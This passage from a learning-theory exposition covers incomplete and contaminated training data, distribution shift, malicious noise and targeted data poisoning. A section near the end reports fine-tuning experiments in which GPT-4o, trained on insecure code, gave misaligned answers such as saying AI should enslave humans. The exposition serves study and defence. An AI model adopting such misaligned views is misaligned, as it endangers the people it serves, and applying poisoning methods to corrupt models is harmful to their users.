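Random sampling doesn't change which classes are learnable in Lu's sense, much as in Angluin's 1988 theorem. If some finite sequence of instances causes more than $m(h)$ mistakes, then a distribution that gives each instance in it a positive probability will produce that sequence with positive probability. Lu's criterion is strict because it requires the mistakes to stop. On uniform random numbers, the threshold learner's mistakes become very rare but continue forever.

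### When the limit is a guess

Critics can object that $\sigma$, or the set of permitted distributions, is another untested assumption. In the smoothed model, the learner sees only one draw from each distribution, so it learns little about how concentrated that distribution was. Hanneke proves that when there are infinitely many possible instances, no statistical test can reliably decide from the data whether a process admits universal learning. Smoothness also needs a source of noise, which measurement error may provide for temperature readings but which spam can lack, since the spammer can send exactly the intended message.

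Supporters can answer that a wrong guess about $\sigma$ often has little effect on the guarantee. For thresholds over a million rounds, lowering $\sigma$ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the main term of Haghtalab and colleagues' bound by only about 15%. The bound becomes useless only when $\sigma$ is exponentially small in $T$, which is roughly the precision the bisecting adversary needs. A theorem that assumes independence gives no comparable estimate of how much worse the learner does when the data are slightly dependent.

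In theory, a learner can tolerate even extreme concentration. Suppose that each instance is a list of 1,000 yes-or-no features, and that the adversary can confine it to one part in $2^{900}$ of all possible lists. Linear classifiers on these lists have VC dimension 1,001. If one ignores constants, the bound still falls below 0.1 excess mistakes per round after 80 million rounds, although the learner that achieves it would take far too long to run.

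Whether smoothness is a weaker assumption than independence depends on whether the learner knows the base measure. If the learner doesn't, smoothness is clearly weaker, because $\sigma = 1$ means independent draws from an unknown distribution and any smaller $\sigma$ allows more data streams. But lowering $\sigma$ by a factor of a thousand then multiplies the regret bound by about 32. The logarithmic bound grows much more slowly as $\sigma$ falls, though it requires a known base measure, which a PAC learner doesn't need. To use it, one must know roughly where the data can fall, but not the order in which an adversary will present them.

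## What happens when the training data leave things out

Gold's adversary can delay a string for a trillion steps, but it must eventually show every string. The worst-case criterion therefore doesn't cover data in which some strings never appear, which makes it less demanding than its name suggests. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that training sets keep growing but can't realistically contain every correct statement.

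### One missing string

An *incomplete text* lists only strings of the target language but omits at least one of them. Suppose the class contains just two languages, the set of positive integers and the same set with 0 added. On complete texts, a learner can succeed by guessing the smaller set until it reads a 0, then switching to the larger one. But if a text may omit the 0, the stream 1, 2, 3, … could come from either language. The learner makes the same guesses in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

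A missing string can also make a larger class unlearnable. In an example from Kleinberg and Wei, the class contains every set formed by removing one number from the positive integers, and one further set containing all the positive integers and −1. On complete texts, a learner can identify this class by guessing the set that lacks the smallest positive integer it hasn't yet seen, and switching to the further set if −1 appears. If every text leaves out −1, a text for the further set contains only the positive integers, and the set of all positive integers has no tell-tale in this class. No learner can then identify the class, even if it knows which string is missing.

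Missing data can prevent learning even when the languages share no strings. Any single string then identifies the language, but a computer program must also write down a correct description of it. Suppose language $n$ consists of infinitely many strings marked $n$ and one string that contains a code number unique to that language. If the code string is missing, the program has to supply the code itself. Each program can do this for at most one way of assigning codes to languages. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many assignments, so for almost all assignments every program fails.

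Missing data also limit which functions a learner can identify from a text that lists inputs with their values. A function is *self-describing* if its value at 0 is the number of a program that computes it. A learner can identify all such functions by reading that value and guessing it, but no learner can identify them all if the value at 0 may be missing.

For functions, omissions do more harm than false values. If finitely many false values enter an otherwise complete text, the learner can discard every input that appears with two different values. Only finitely many inputs are then missing, so any learner that handles omissions can be adapted to handle false values. The converse fails because an omission produces no contradiction for the learner to detect.

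The comparison between missing and false data is less one-sided for languages, since a learner can identify some classes when one string is missing but not when one false string is present. *Open Problems in Systems That Learn* (1994) proves that a learner can identify strictly more classes from texts with false strings than from texts that may have both false strings and omissions.

Omissions can also follow a pattern. *Robust Identification in the Limit from Incomplete Positive Data* (Kaelbling, Lambert and Heinz, 2023) studies data in which certain kinds of examples are always absent. One motivating example is the sound pattern of a language, which linguists can describe as several rules that every word obeys. A child learning one of these rules never hears a word that obeys it but breaks another.

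### Generating from part of a language

Generation tolerates omissions much better than identification does. Charikar and Pabbaraju's learner needs a number of distinct strings that depends on the target but not on the order of the text, and it works unchanged when strings are missing. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, explain that any finite beginning of an incomplete text could also begin a complete one, so the learner's output must be correct after the same number of distinct strings. The text only has to contain infinitely many strings of the target.

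Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can fail on an incomplete text. Suppose the list of languages is $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{1\}$, $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{2\}$, $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{3\}$ and so on, the target is $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{3\}$, and the text is 2, 4, 6, … The first language always fits the data and no other language lies inside it. The algorithm therefore keeps generating from the first language and forever outputs 3, the only positive integer outside the target.

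Kleinberg and Wei call data of this kind a *partial enumeration* and fix the algorithm with intersections. At step $t$, the learner lists the languages that fit the data, in their original order. It intersects as many of the first $t$ as it can while the intersection stays infinite, then outputs an unseen string from the result. In the example, the text has reached $2t$ by step $t$, and the first $t$ languages that fit lack $1, 3, 5, \ldots, 2t-1$ respectively. The learner outputs $2t+1$, which is correct from the second step on.

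The same method works for every countable class. As on complete texts, every language that precedes the target on the list and lacks a shown string eventually drops out. The target and the remaining languages before it then have an infinite intersection, because they all contain the shown strings. From then on, the learner always includes the target in its intersection, so its outputs belong to the target.

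The learner succeeds even though it can't name any language contained in the target. In the example, it would have to name $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{3\}$ itself, but it can't tell from the even numbers which odd number the target excludes.

For uncountable classes, a single omission from the data can make the learner fail. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang describe a class with two kinds of sets of integers. Sets of the first kind contain 0 and all integers from some point upwards. Sets of the second kind lack 0 but contain all the negative integers. Beyond this, the sets may contain any integers. On complete texts, the learner can succeed by outputting new negative numbers until it sees a 0 and ever larger positive numbers after that.

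If the text may omit 0, an adversary can defeat every learner. It shows 1, 2, 3, … until the learner outputs 0 or an unseen positive number. The learner must eventually do this, because the target could be a set of the first kind. The adversary then shows −1, never shows the learner's number, and continues with larger numbers until the learner does the same. Repeating this with −2, −3 and so on produces a complete text for a set of the second kind on which the learner is wrong infinitely often. For every $i$, a similar class is learnable with $i$ omissions but not with $i+1$.

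Omissions also reduce how much of the target a learner can cover. If the shown strings have lower density $\alpha$ in the target, the lower density that Kleinberg and Wei's learner guarantees for its output falls from 1/2 to $\alpha/2$. For example, a learner that sees a tenth of the language is guaranteed to produce only a twentieth of it.

No learner can guarantee more. Suppose the target is the set of positive integers, but the set of even numbers is also in the class and the text contains only even numbers. A learner that must eventually stop making mistakes has to stick to even numbers, since they might be the whole target. As before, the adversary can take half of these first, which leaves the learner with a quarter of the positive integers.

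To reach $\alpha/2$, Kleinberg and Wei's learner has to avoid spending too long on small intersections. Its intersection shrinks as it adds languages and can grow again when a new string rules out a language. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, at infinitely many steps, the intersection contains every string that will ever appear in the text, although the learner can't tell which steps these are. Whenever the intersection shrinks or grows, the learner puts unused strings from the larger of the old and new intersections on a priority list and outputs the earliest ones first.

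A learner can cover far more of the language if it may keep making mistakes at an ever lower rate. Strauss and colleagues show that if the shown strings have an upper density of $\beta$, some learner reaches a lower density of at least $1-\beta$. For a text that shows a tenth of the language, the guarantee is 90% instead of 5%. One such learner guesses at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, outputting the first string that neither side has used from a list of all possible strings. At other steps it uses the intersection method.

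Every string of the target then eventually appears in either the text or the output. The learner gambles only 19 times in the first million steps, so the fraction of its outputs that are mistakes tends to zero. But the gambles also add coverage slowly, since the hundredth comes at step $2^{100}$.

### Identifying something in between

When the text is incomplete, identifying the exact target is often too much to ask. If the candidates are the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3, and the text lists only multiples of 6, nothing in the data can decide between them. Kleinberg and Wei therefore revise the goal. If $S$ is the set of strings that the text shows and $L$ is the target, the learner's guess $H_t$ must from some time on satisfy

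$$S \subseteq H_t \subseteq L$$

On a complete text, $S = L$, so this is the usual goal of identifying the target exactly. The guess may be an intersection of several languages in the class. In the example, the multiples of 6 are a correct guess whichever candidate is the target.

The class that contains the set of multiples of $i$ for every positive integer $i$ is learnable in this sense. The learner guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. On a text that begins 60, 36, 90, this divisor is 60, then 12, then 6. The divisor can decrease only finitely many times, and the multiples of its final value include every number shown. These multiples all belong to the target, because if the target is the multiples of $i$, then $i$ divides every number in the text and therefore divides their greatest common divisor.

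The class of sets that lack exactly one positive integer isn't learnable in this sense, although it is identifiable from complete texts. An adversary can show even numbers but withhold one of them until the learner guesses the set that lacks it. A successful learner must eventually do so, because the withheld number could be the one missing from the target. The adversary then shows that number and withholds another. The full stream lists every even number, so it is an incomplete text for the set that lacks 1, but the learner infinitely often guesses a set that lacks one of those even numbers.

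Kleinberg and Wei generalise this example to a condition on the whole class. For every language $L$ in the class $C$ and every infinite $S \subseteq L$, there must be a tell-tale within $S$:

$$\text{some finite } T \subseteq S \text{ is such that every } L' \in C \text{ with } T \subseteq L' \text{ and } L' \cap S \text{ infinite satisfies } S \subseteq L'$$

Kleinberg and Wei express this in topological terms, requiring that finite evidence separate each language from those that cover strictly less of $S$. Topologists call this property $T_D$ separation. Kleinberg and Wei show that Angluin's condition for complete texts is also a version of it.

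An adversary like the one above shows that the condition is necessary. Kleinberg and Wei state that it is also sufficient, but their proof doesn't establish this, because its learner can fail on a class that meets the condition. Suppose the class contains $\mathbb{N}$ and, for each $i$, the set containing 2, 4, …, $2i$ and all powers of the $i$-th odd prime. Suppose also that $\mathbb{N}$ is first on the list and the text is 2, 4, 6, …. Their learner intersects $\mathbb{N}$ with the first other set that fits. When the text has reached $2t$, it guesses a set that leaves out $2t+2$, so no guess contains every number in the text. A learner that guessed $\mathbb{N}$ until an odd number appeared would avoid this error.

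Deleting finitely many strings from every language never changes whether a class is learnable under the revised goal, whereas deleting −1 made the earlier class unidentifiable under exact identification. A learner for the shortened languages also works for the original ones if it ignores the deleted strings while choosing its guess and then adds back any it has seen.

### Test inputs unlike the training data

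In classification, data leave something out when the training examples come from one distribution $P$ and the model is then used on inputs from another distribution $Q$. This is called *distribution shift*, and it violates the PAC assumption that both sets of inputs come from the same distribution. In the earlier example, a machine fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1. Suppose the engineers have records only for temperatures up to 0.4, and the machine never failed. Every threshold above 0.4 fits these records. If the new temperatures are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, then whatever threshold the learner picks, it will be wrong at least half the time for some true threshold that fits the records. More records from below 0.4 wouldn't help.

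One traditional response is to bound the extra error by a distance between the two distributions. If the target $f$ and the learner's classifier $h$ both belong to the class $C$, then

$$\Pr_Q[h \ne f] \;\le\; \Pr_P[h \ne f] + \sup_{c, c' \in C} \big|\Pr_Q[c \ne c'] - \Pr_P[c \ne c']\big|$$

The last term measures how much more often two classifiers can disagree on one distribution than on the other. It equals 1 in the example, because a threshold just above 0.4 and a threshold of 1 agree on all the old temperatures and disagree on nearly all the new ones. The bound is correct but useless here, and the term can be very hard to compute for richer classes of classifiers.

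### Declining to answer

A learner can do better if it is allowed to decline to label some inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives such a learner $n$ labelled training examples and a batch of $n$ unlabelled test inputs. An adversary who knows the training data and the algorithm may choose the test inputs. The only link between the two sets is that the same classifier from a known class labels both.

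In its simplest form, the learner finds a classifier $h$ that fits all the training labels. It then looks for a second classifier that also fits them but disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains on the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. When no such classifier remains, it labels the remaining inputs with $h$. The target always fits the training labels, so it can then disagree with $h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs.

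The learner also rarely abstains on inputs like those it trained on. Each round removes more than $\varepsilon n$ test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The region where the learner abstains contains no training examples, and a few classifiers are enough to describe it. By the usual PAC reasoning, its probability under $P$ is then at most about $d/(\varepsilon n)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and logarithmic factors are ignored. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

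$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{d/n}$$

for both the errors and the needless abstentions. With $d = 10$ and 100,000 training examples, this is about 1%.

In the machine example, the learner abstains on almost all temperatures above 0.4. If the records had included failures at 0.3 and at every higher temperature tried, it would confidently predict failure at 0.9, even with no records near that temperature. The learner abstains where the class and the records together don't determine the answer, which may not be true of every unfamiliar input.

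The guarantee doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on inputs that are very different from its training data. The learner could meet it by labelling none of them, which would be safe but of little use to the engineers. The search for a disagreeing classifier can also be very slow, even for linear classifiers.

### Detecting unrepresentative data

A learner can't tell from a text alone whether anything is missing, because any finite beginning of an incomplete text could also begin a complete one. It needs something to compare the text with, such as a claim about how the data should be distributed or a sample of the inputs it will face later.

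Many fast learning algorithms have guarantees that assume a particular input distribution, such as a Gaussian (bell curve). *Testing Distributional Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) studies *testable learning*, in which a tester examines the data before anyone relies on the learner. If the data have the assumed distribution, the tester must accept with high probability. If the tester accepts, the learner's error must be close to the lowest that any classifier in the class being learned achieves, even if the assumption is false.

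For linear classifiers, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks only the averages of products of a few features at a time, because their learner's guarantee depends on nothing else. The tester doesn't have to confirm that the data are Gaussian. No finite sample could do that, because a distribution over a huge but finite set of randomly chosen points would look Gaussian until points began to repeat. If someone had removed every example whose first feature was positive, that feature's average would no longer be near zero, and the tester would reject the data.

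Testing can take a lot of computation. With $n$ features, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's method for linear classifiers takes about $n^{1/\varepsilon^4}$ steps. For some other classes, they prove that any tester and learner together need far more time than the best learner that relies on the assumption without testing it. Even when the data pass the test, accuracy is guaranteed only on the distribution that supplied the training data, so the engineers could still be wrong about higher temperatures.

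*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. If the learner accepts the test inputs, its classifier must have low error on the test distribution. It must also accept with high probability when the training and test inputs have the same distribution. For linear classifiers, the learner in effect checks that the classifiers it can't rule out from the training data rarely disagree on the test inputs.

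This approach gives efficient algorithms for linear classifiers and some other classes, but only when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. It also accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. If half the new temperatures were below 0.4, Goldwasser and colleagues' learner could label that half, while this approach might reject all the new temperatures.

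None of these methods can detect a change in the correct labels. If the machine wears out and starts failing at 0.2, the temperatures in the test sample may look just like those in the training data. In that case, no learner could detect the change without labels from the new period.

### Language models trained on narrow data

These guarantees require a known class that contains the right classifier, and nobody can specify such a class for a large language model. Experiments can still show what such models do outside the range of their training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small dataset. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

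They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Models fine-tuned on secure code almost never did, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

This experiment breaks the assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, since the fine-tuning examples were all about code and the questions were not. The examples also fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave badly towards the user, and they included no cases that would separate the two. The result for the security class suggests that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. But the 20% figure comes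 from questions the researchers selected, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Training data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and more than 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In follow-up work, the same group obtained a model that gave bad advice only about medicine by adding a penalty for changes in its behaviour on other topics, which supplied information that the narrow dataset had left out.

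In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone develop biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these models had much less knowledge of the topic but did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing kind of text.

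The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues breaks the assumption of a complete text, but it doesn't test the theorems about partial enumeration, which concern whether the strings a learner eventually produces are valid. The experiment measured what models knew after a finite amount of training. Detailed facts about biology are hard to infer from other text, unlike the broad misbehaviour in the fine-tuning experiments, so a model is less likely to fill this gap by itself. The models trained on filtered data could still use the missing facts when these appeared in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection if a model can search the web.

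## What happens when the training data contain false or planted examples

Gold's adversary also cannot include strings from outside the target language in a text. Meeting the worst-case criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner can handle typing errors, falsehoods or planted examples.

A single planted example can make a learner settle on the wrong set. Consider the class of sets $L_n = \{1, \dots, n\}$, without the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all positive integers. A learner can identify this class from every text by guessing the segment up to the largest number seen. Suppose that the target is $\{1,2\}$ and someone plants a 3. The stream then contains only 1, 2 and 3, so it is also a text for $\{1,2,3\}$. Any learner that identifies $\{1,2,3\}$ from every text must therefore settle on $\{1,2,3\}$ here, which is wrong.

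### When random sampling exposes a planted example

A text for $\{1,2,3\}$ in which 3 appears only once is legitimate but unusual. If the genuine strings are random draws and 3 belongs to the language, it would keep appearing. Suppose again that the number $i$ has weight $2^{-i}$, rescaled so that the weights of each segment sum to 1. Draws from $\{1,2\}$ then produce 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and draws from $\{1,2,3\}$ produce 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. After 100 draws from $\{1,2,3\}$, the chance of having seen 3 at most once is about four in a million.

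A learner that knows the weights can ignore the 3s. The long-run share of 1s is 1 for $L_1$, 2/3 for $L_2$, 4/7 for $L_3$, 8/15 for $L_4$ and so on, so the learner can guess the segment whose value is closest to the share it observes. Planted strings don't change the limit of that share as long as their fraction of the stream tends to zero, even if there are infinitely many of them.

A learner that doesn't know the weights can still cope with finitely many planted strings. It can guess the segment that ends at the largest number that has appeared at least $\sqrt m$ times in the first $m$ items. The count of a genuine number grows in proportion to $m$ and eventually passes $\sqrt m$, while the count of a planted number stops growing.

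But without the weights, planted strings can defeat every learner even if their share shrinks to zero. The supplier plants 3s at a steady rate until the learner guesses $\{1,2,3\}$. The learner must eventually do so, because the stream looks like random draws from $\{1,2,3\}$ in which 3 happens to be rare. The supplier then halves the rate until the learner makes the same guess again, and repeats this forever, so the learner never settles on the true set, $\{1,2\}$.

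When the planted share stays constant, knowing the weights doesn't help either. Suppose that the target is $\{1,2\}$ and that each item has a 1/7 chance of being a planted 3. The probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are then

$$\tfrac67 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac47, \qquad \tfrac67 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac27, \qquad \tfrac17,$$

which are exactly those of $\{1,2,3\}$. No statistical test can tell the two sources apart, however much data it uses.

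In general, a supplier can disguise $L_n$ as $L_{n+1}$ by planting the number $n+1$ as often as it would occur in genuine draws from $L_{n+1}$. The share this takes is

$$\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{1 - 2^{-(n+1)}} = \frac{1}{2^{n+1}-1}.$$

For $n = 9$ this share is 1/1023, and for $n = 19$ it is less than one in a million. A supplier who can plant only one item in a thousand can therefore disguise $\{1,\dots,9\}$ as $\{1,\dots,10\}$, though not $\{1,2\}$ as $\{1,2,3\}$. Any constant share of planted items, however small, is enough to disguise some set in the class.

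### Malicious noise

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study PAC learning with worst-case errors in the training data. They use a model Valiant introduced in 1985, in which each training example is genuine with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise chosen by an adversary who knows the target, the distribution and the current state of the learner. PAC learning assumes nothing about the distribution of the inputs, so Kearns and Li didn't want to assume that errors take a convenient form. A hardware fault, for instance, may be rare but corrupt a whole run of data when it happens.

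They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the noise rate is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or higher. The proof, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) also sets out, needs only two instances $u$ and $v$ and two classifiers that agree on $u$ but not on $v$. Let $v$ have probability $\varepsilon$ and $u$ the rest. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it presents $v$ with the wrong label. The learner then sees $v$ with the right label at rate $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and with the wrong label at rate $\eta$. These rates are equal when

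$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At that point the data look the same whichever classifier is the target. Any label the learner gives $v$ is wrong for one of the two targets, which results in an error of $\varepsilon$. A learner can therefore guarantee an error below 1% only if fewer than one in 101 examples is bad.

The segments follow the same formula, $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, if the supplier may tamper with the data whichever segment is the target. If the target is $\{1,2\}$, the supplier plants a 3 in one item out of eight. If the target is $\{1,2,3\}$, the supplier instead plants extra 1s and 2s, in the ratio two to one, in one item out of eight. Both streams then contain 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 14 : 7 : 3. The two original distributions differ by $\varepsilon = 1/7$, so the formula gives 1/8, which is the share of items planted in each stream.

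Learning also takes many examples when the noise rate is just below the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner whose noise rate is $\Delta$ below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error and $d$ is the VC dimension. With a target error of 1% and a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point, the first term alone is a million.

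Part of the error comes from requiring the learner to give $v$ a fixed label. A hypothesis that labels $v$ by a fair coin toss is wrong there only half the time, whichever target is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that randomised hypotheses can halve the error of $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for every class of finite VC dimension, with a reasonable number of examples. This settles a question open since 1999. Servedio states the limit on the noise rate as $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, which corresponds to randomised hypotheses.

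Blanc also points out that the bound for deterministic hypotheses depends on a "heavy" instance, one that appears many times in the data. Without heavy instances, a learner can fix the coin tosses in advance, one for each instance, and get a deterministic hypothesis with nearly the same error.

Knowing the input distribution helps here too. In a harsher model called *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which fraction $\eta$ of it to alter. Blanc shows that the best error a randomised hypothesis can guarantee is $1.5\eta$ if the learner must handle every distribution, but only $\eta$ if it knows the distribution of the inputs. A clean sample of unlabelled inputs is enough to achieve the $\eta$ guarantee.

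Random errors do far less harm than errors chosen by an adversary. If an annotator flips each label with probability 20%, the instance $v$ still arrives with the right label four times out of five, and a learner that sees it often enough can use the majority label. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed that learners can tolerate high rates of such random errors. An adversary who controls a much smaller share of the data does more damage by using all of it on $v$.

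### Attacks on one chosen input

Kearns and Li's adversary wants to raise the average error, but a real attacker may care about a single case. For example, a loan applicant may want the bank's model to approve one application. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary that can replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples and, unlike the learner, knows the test input. If some classifier in the class is always right, the smallest error a learner can guarantee is of order $d\eta$, where $d$ is again the VC dimension.

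The factor $d$ appears because the adversary can use all its replacements on the test input. For example, suppose a class shatters eleven instances, of which ten have probability 0.1% each and the last has 99%. In 100,000 training examples, each of the ten appears about 100 times. An adversary that may replace 200 examples can relabel every copy of whichever one is about to be tested. A learner that predicts the labels it saw is then wrong whenever the test input is one of the ten, which gives an error of 1%. If the adversary did not know the test input, it could relabel only about two of the ten, for an error of about 0.2%.

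A learner can keep the error to this order by using a majority vote. Suppose there are a million training examples and the adversary may replace 100 of them. The learner divides the data into 400 blocks of 2,500, trains a classifier on each, and predicts the label that most of them choose. The adversary can tamper with at most 100 blocks, so the majority is wrong on a test input only if at least 100 of the classifiers would have been wrong on it without any tampering. If the average error of these untampered classifiers is $q$, this happens on at most a fraction $4q$ of test inputs. For the best learners $q$ is about $d/2{,}500$, so the error is at most about $16\,d\eta$.

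For most inputs, Hanneke and colleagues' learner can also output how many training examples could be replaced without changing its prediction. This certifies that the prediction is stable, but it may still be incorrect.

The guarantee weakens quickly for complicated classes. Linear classifiers on 1,000 features have VC dimension 1,001, so if the adversary controls one example in a thousand, $d\eta$ is about 1 and the bound is vacuous. The guarantee also weakens when no classifier in the class is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show that in some cases an attack can then make any deterministic learner err at least twice as often as the best classifier. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that randomised learners do better, with an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$. Ignoring constants, this is 1% for $d = 10$ and one bad example in 100,000, compared with 0.01% when a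 perfect classifier exists.

### Identifying a language despite false strings

Labels give a learner some defence against false examples, because a false label can conflict with a true one. Kearns and Li found that learners that use only positive examples tolerate less malicious noise than learners that also use negative ones. A text has only positive examples, so nothing in it directly contradicts a false string.

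If a text may contain up to $k$ false strings, a learner cannot tell two languages apart when each has at most $k$ strings that the other lacks, because a stream that lists the strings of both is a valid text for each. This happened with $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ for $k = 1$. It can also happen with a class that is learnable from clean texts, such as the sets that lack exactly one positive integer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* that if one false string is allowed, the stream 1, 2, 3, … is a text for every set in this class.

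Other classes remain learnable because their languages differ in infinitely many strings. One example is the class that contains, for each positive integer, the set of its multiples. A learner that guesses the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen can fail because of a single false number. A learner that expects at most one false number can instead guess the largest number that divides all but at most one of the distinct numbers seen. On a text that begins 60, 7, 36, 90, this rule excludes the planted 7 and guesses 60, 12 and 6 after the second, third and fourth items. The same rule works for any known number of false strings if it allows that many exceptions.

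A learner can detect false examples if the data take a different form. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees pairs of strings. In a genuine pair, exactly one string belongs to the target, but the learner isn't told which. If the target is the set of all positive integers except 5, every genuine pair contains 5, so a pair such as 1 and 2 must be false. The learner can count how many pairs omit each number. If only finitely many pairs are false, the count for 5 eventually stops growing, while the count for every other number grows forever. A learner can therefore identify the class of sets that omit exactly one positive integer despite any finite number of false pairs, although one false string in an ordinary text makes the class unidentifiable.

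For such pairs, Li and colleagues found exactly when a learner can identify a class despite $k$ false ones. If neither of two languages in the class contains the other, the two must together cover all possible strings and share more than $2k$ of them. Each language also needs a stronger tell-tale, which is a finite set of its strings. Every smaller language in the class must lack more than $2k$ of the strings in that set. The threshold is $2k$ rather than $k$ because the adversary can use $k$ false pairs to disguise either language. If the number of false pairs may grow without limit, however slowly, then for any two languages some stream fits both equally well, so no class with at least two members can be identified.

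### Generating despite false strings

A generator only has to produce new, correct strings, so it can tolerate far more contamination. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm fails if the data contain a single false string, but Mehrotra and colleagues make it work with any finite number of false or missing strings. They add to the class every language that differs from a member by finitely many strings, and the enlarged class is still countable.

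Suppose a stream for the target $K$ includes finitely many false strings and omits finitely many true ones. This stream is a clean and complete text for some altered language $K'$ in the enlarged class, so the usual algorithm eventually produces only unseen strings of $K'$. Once all the false strings have appeared, every unseen string of $K'$ also belongs to $K$. This method does not work for identification, because the enlarged class contains $K$ and every set formed by removing one string from $K$, so $K$ has no tell-tale.

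Mehrotra and colleagues prove that every countable class remains generatable when false strings keep arriving forever, provided their share of the first $n$ items tends to zero. This holds even if the stream also leaves out infinitely many true strings. If the share may stay at a fixed level above zero, however small, some classes are no longer generatable.

Their learner ranks the languages and demotes one each time the data fit it too badly. Suppose, for example, that no string repeats and that the $i$-th language on the original list drops one place whenever more than a $2^{-(i+1)}$ share of the strings seen so far lie outside it. If the share of false strings tends to zero, it eventually stays below the target's limit, so the target drops only finitely often. Languages that keep exceeding their limits end up ranked below the target.

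Only finitely many languages then remain ahead of the target, and all of them stay within their allowances. Since the allowances add up to at most 1/2, at least half of the stream belongs to both the target and every language ahead of it. These languages therefore share infinitely many strings, so the intersection method for incomplete texts works if the learner takes the languages in order of rank.

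A class of eleven languages shows how generation can fail when a constant share of the stream is false. The $i$-th language contains every positive integer except those that leave remainder $i$ when divided by 11 (remainder 0 for the eleventh). On the stream 1, 2, 3, …, about 9% of the numbers are false for each language. But no number belongs to all eleven, so every output is wrong for one of them, and for at least one language the learner is wrong infinitely often. The class is not generatable if false strings may make up 10% of the stream. With nine languages or fewer, at most 90% of the items could be false for at least one language, and the learner could safely imitate the rest because they would belong to every language. Mehrotra and colleagues give an exact condition for generatability at each share of false strings.

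Breadth is much more fragile. With finitely many false or missing strings, a learner can still cover as large a fraction of the target as on clean texts. But infinitely many false strings can reduce the coverage to zero, however rare they are. Suppose the class contains only $\mathbb{N}$ and the set of powers of ten. A stream lists the powers of ten in order, except that at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on it lists the next number that isn't a power of ten. This stream is a complete and truthful text for $\mathbb{N}$, and also a text for the powers of ten with a vanishing share of false strings. A learner that must eventually stop making mistakes whichever set is the target has to end up outputting only powers of ten, which have density zero in $\mathbb{N}$.

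The example depends on showing huge numbers early. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also consider an adversary whose $n$-th item must be either a false string or one of the first $Mn$ strings of the target. If the share of false strings tends to zero, a learner facing this adversary can achieve a lower density just below $1/(2M)$ for every countable class. With $M = 5$, the learner covers almost a tenth of the target. They compare this restriction to training language models on easier material first.

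| False strings in the stream | Identifying a segment $L_n$ from any text | Identifying $L_n$ from random draws with known weights | Generating from every countable class | Generating with positive density from every countable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Infinitely many, with a vanishing share | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
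| A constant share | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

For uncountable classes, the exact number of false strings can matter. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang found, for every $i$, a class that a learner can generate with $i$ false strings but not with $i+1$. Charikar and Pabbaraju's guarantee, however, requires that the number of strings the learner needs not depend on their order. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that under this requirement a single false string makes some classes ungeneratable, and that any larger finite number makes no additional classes ungeneratable.

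### Planted documents in language models

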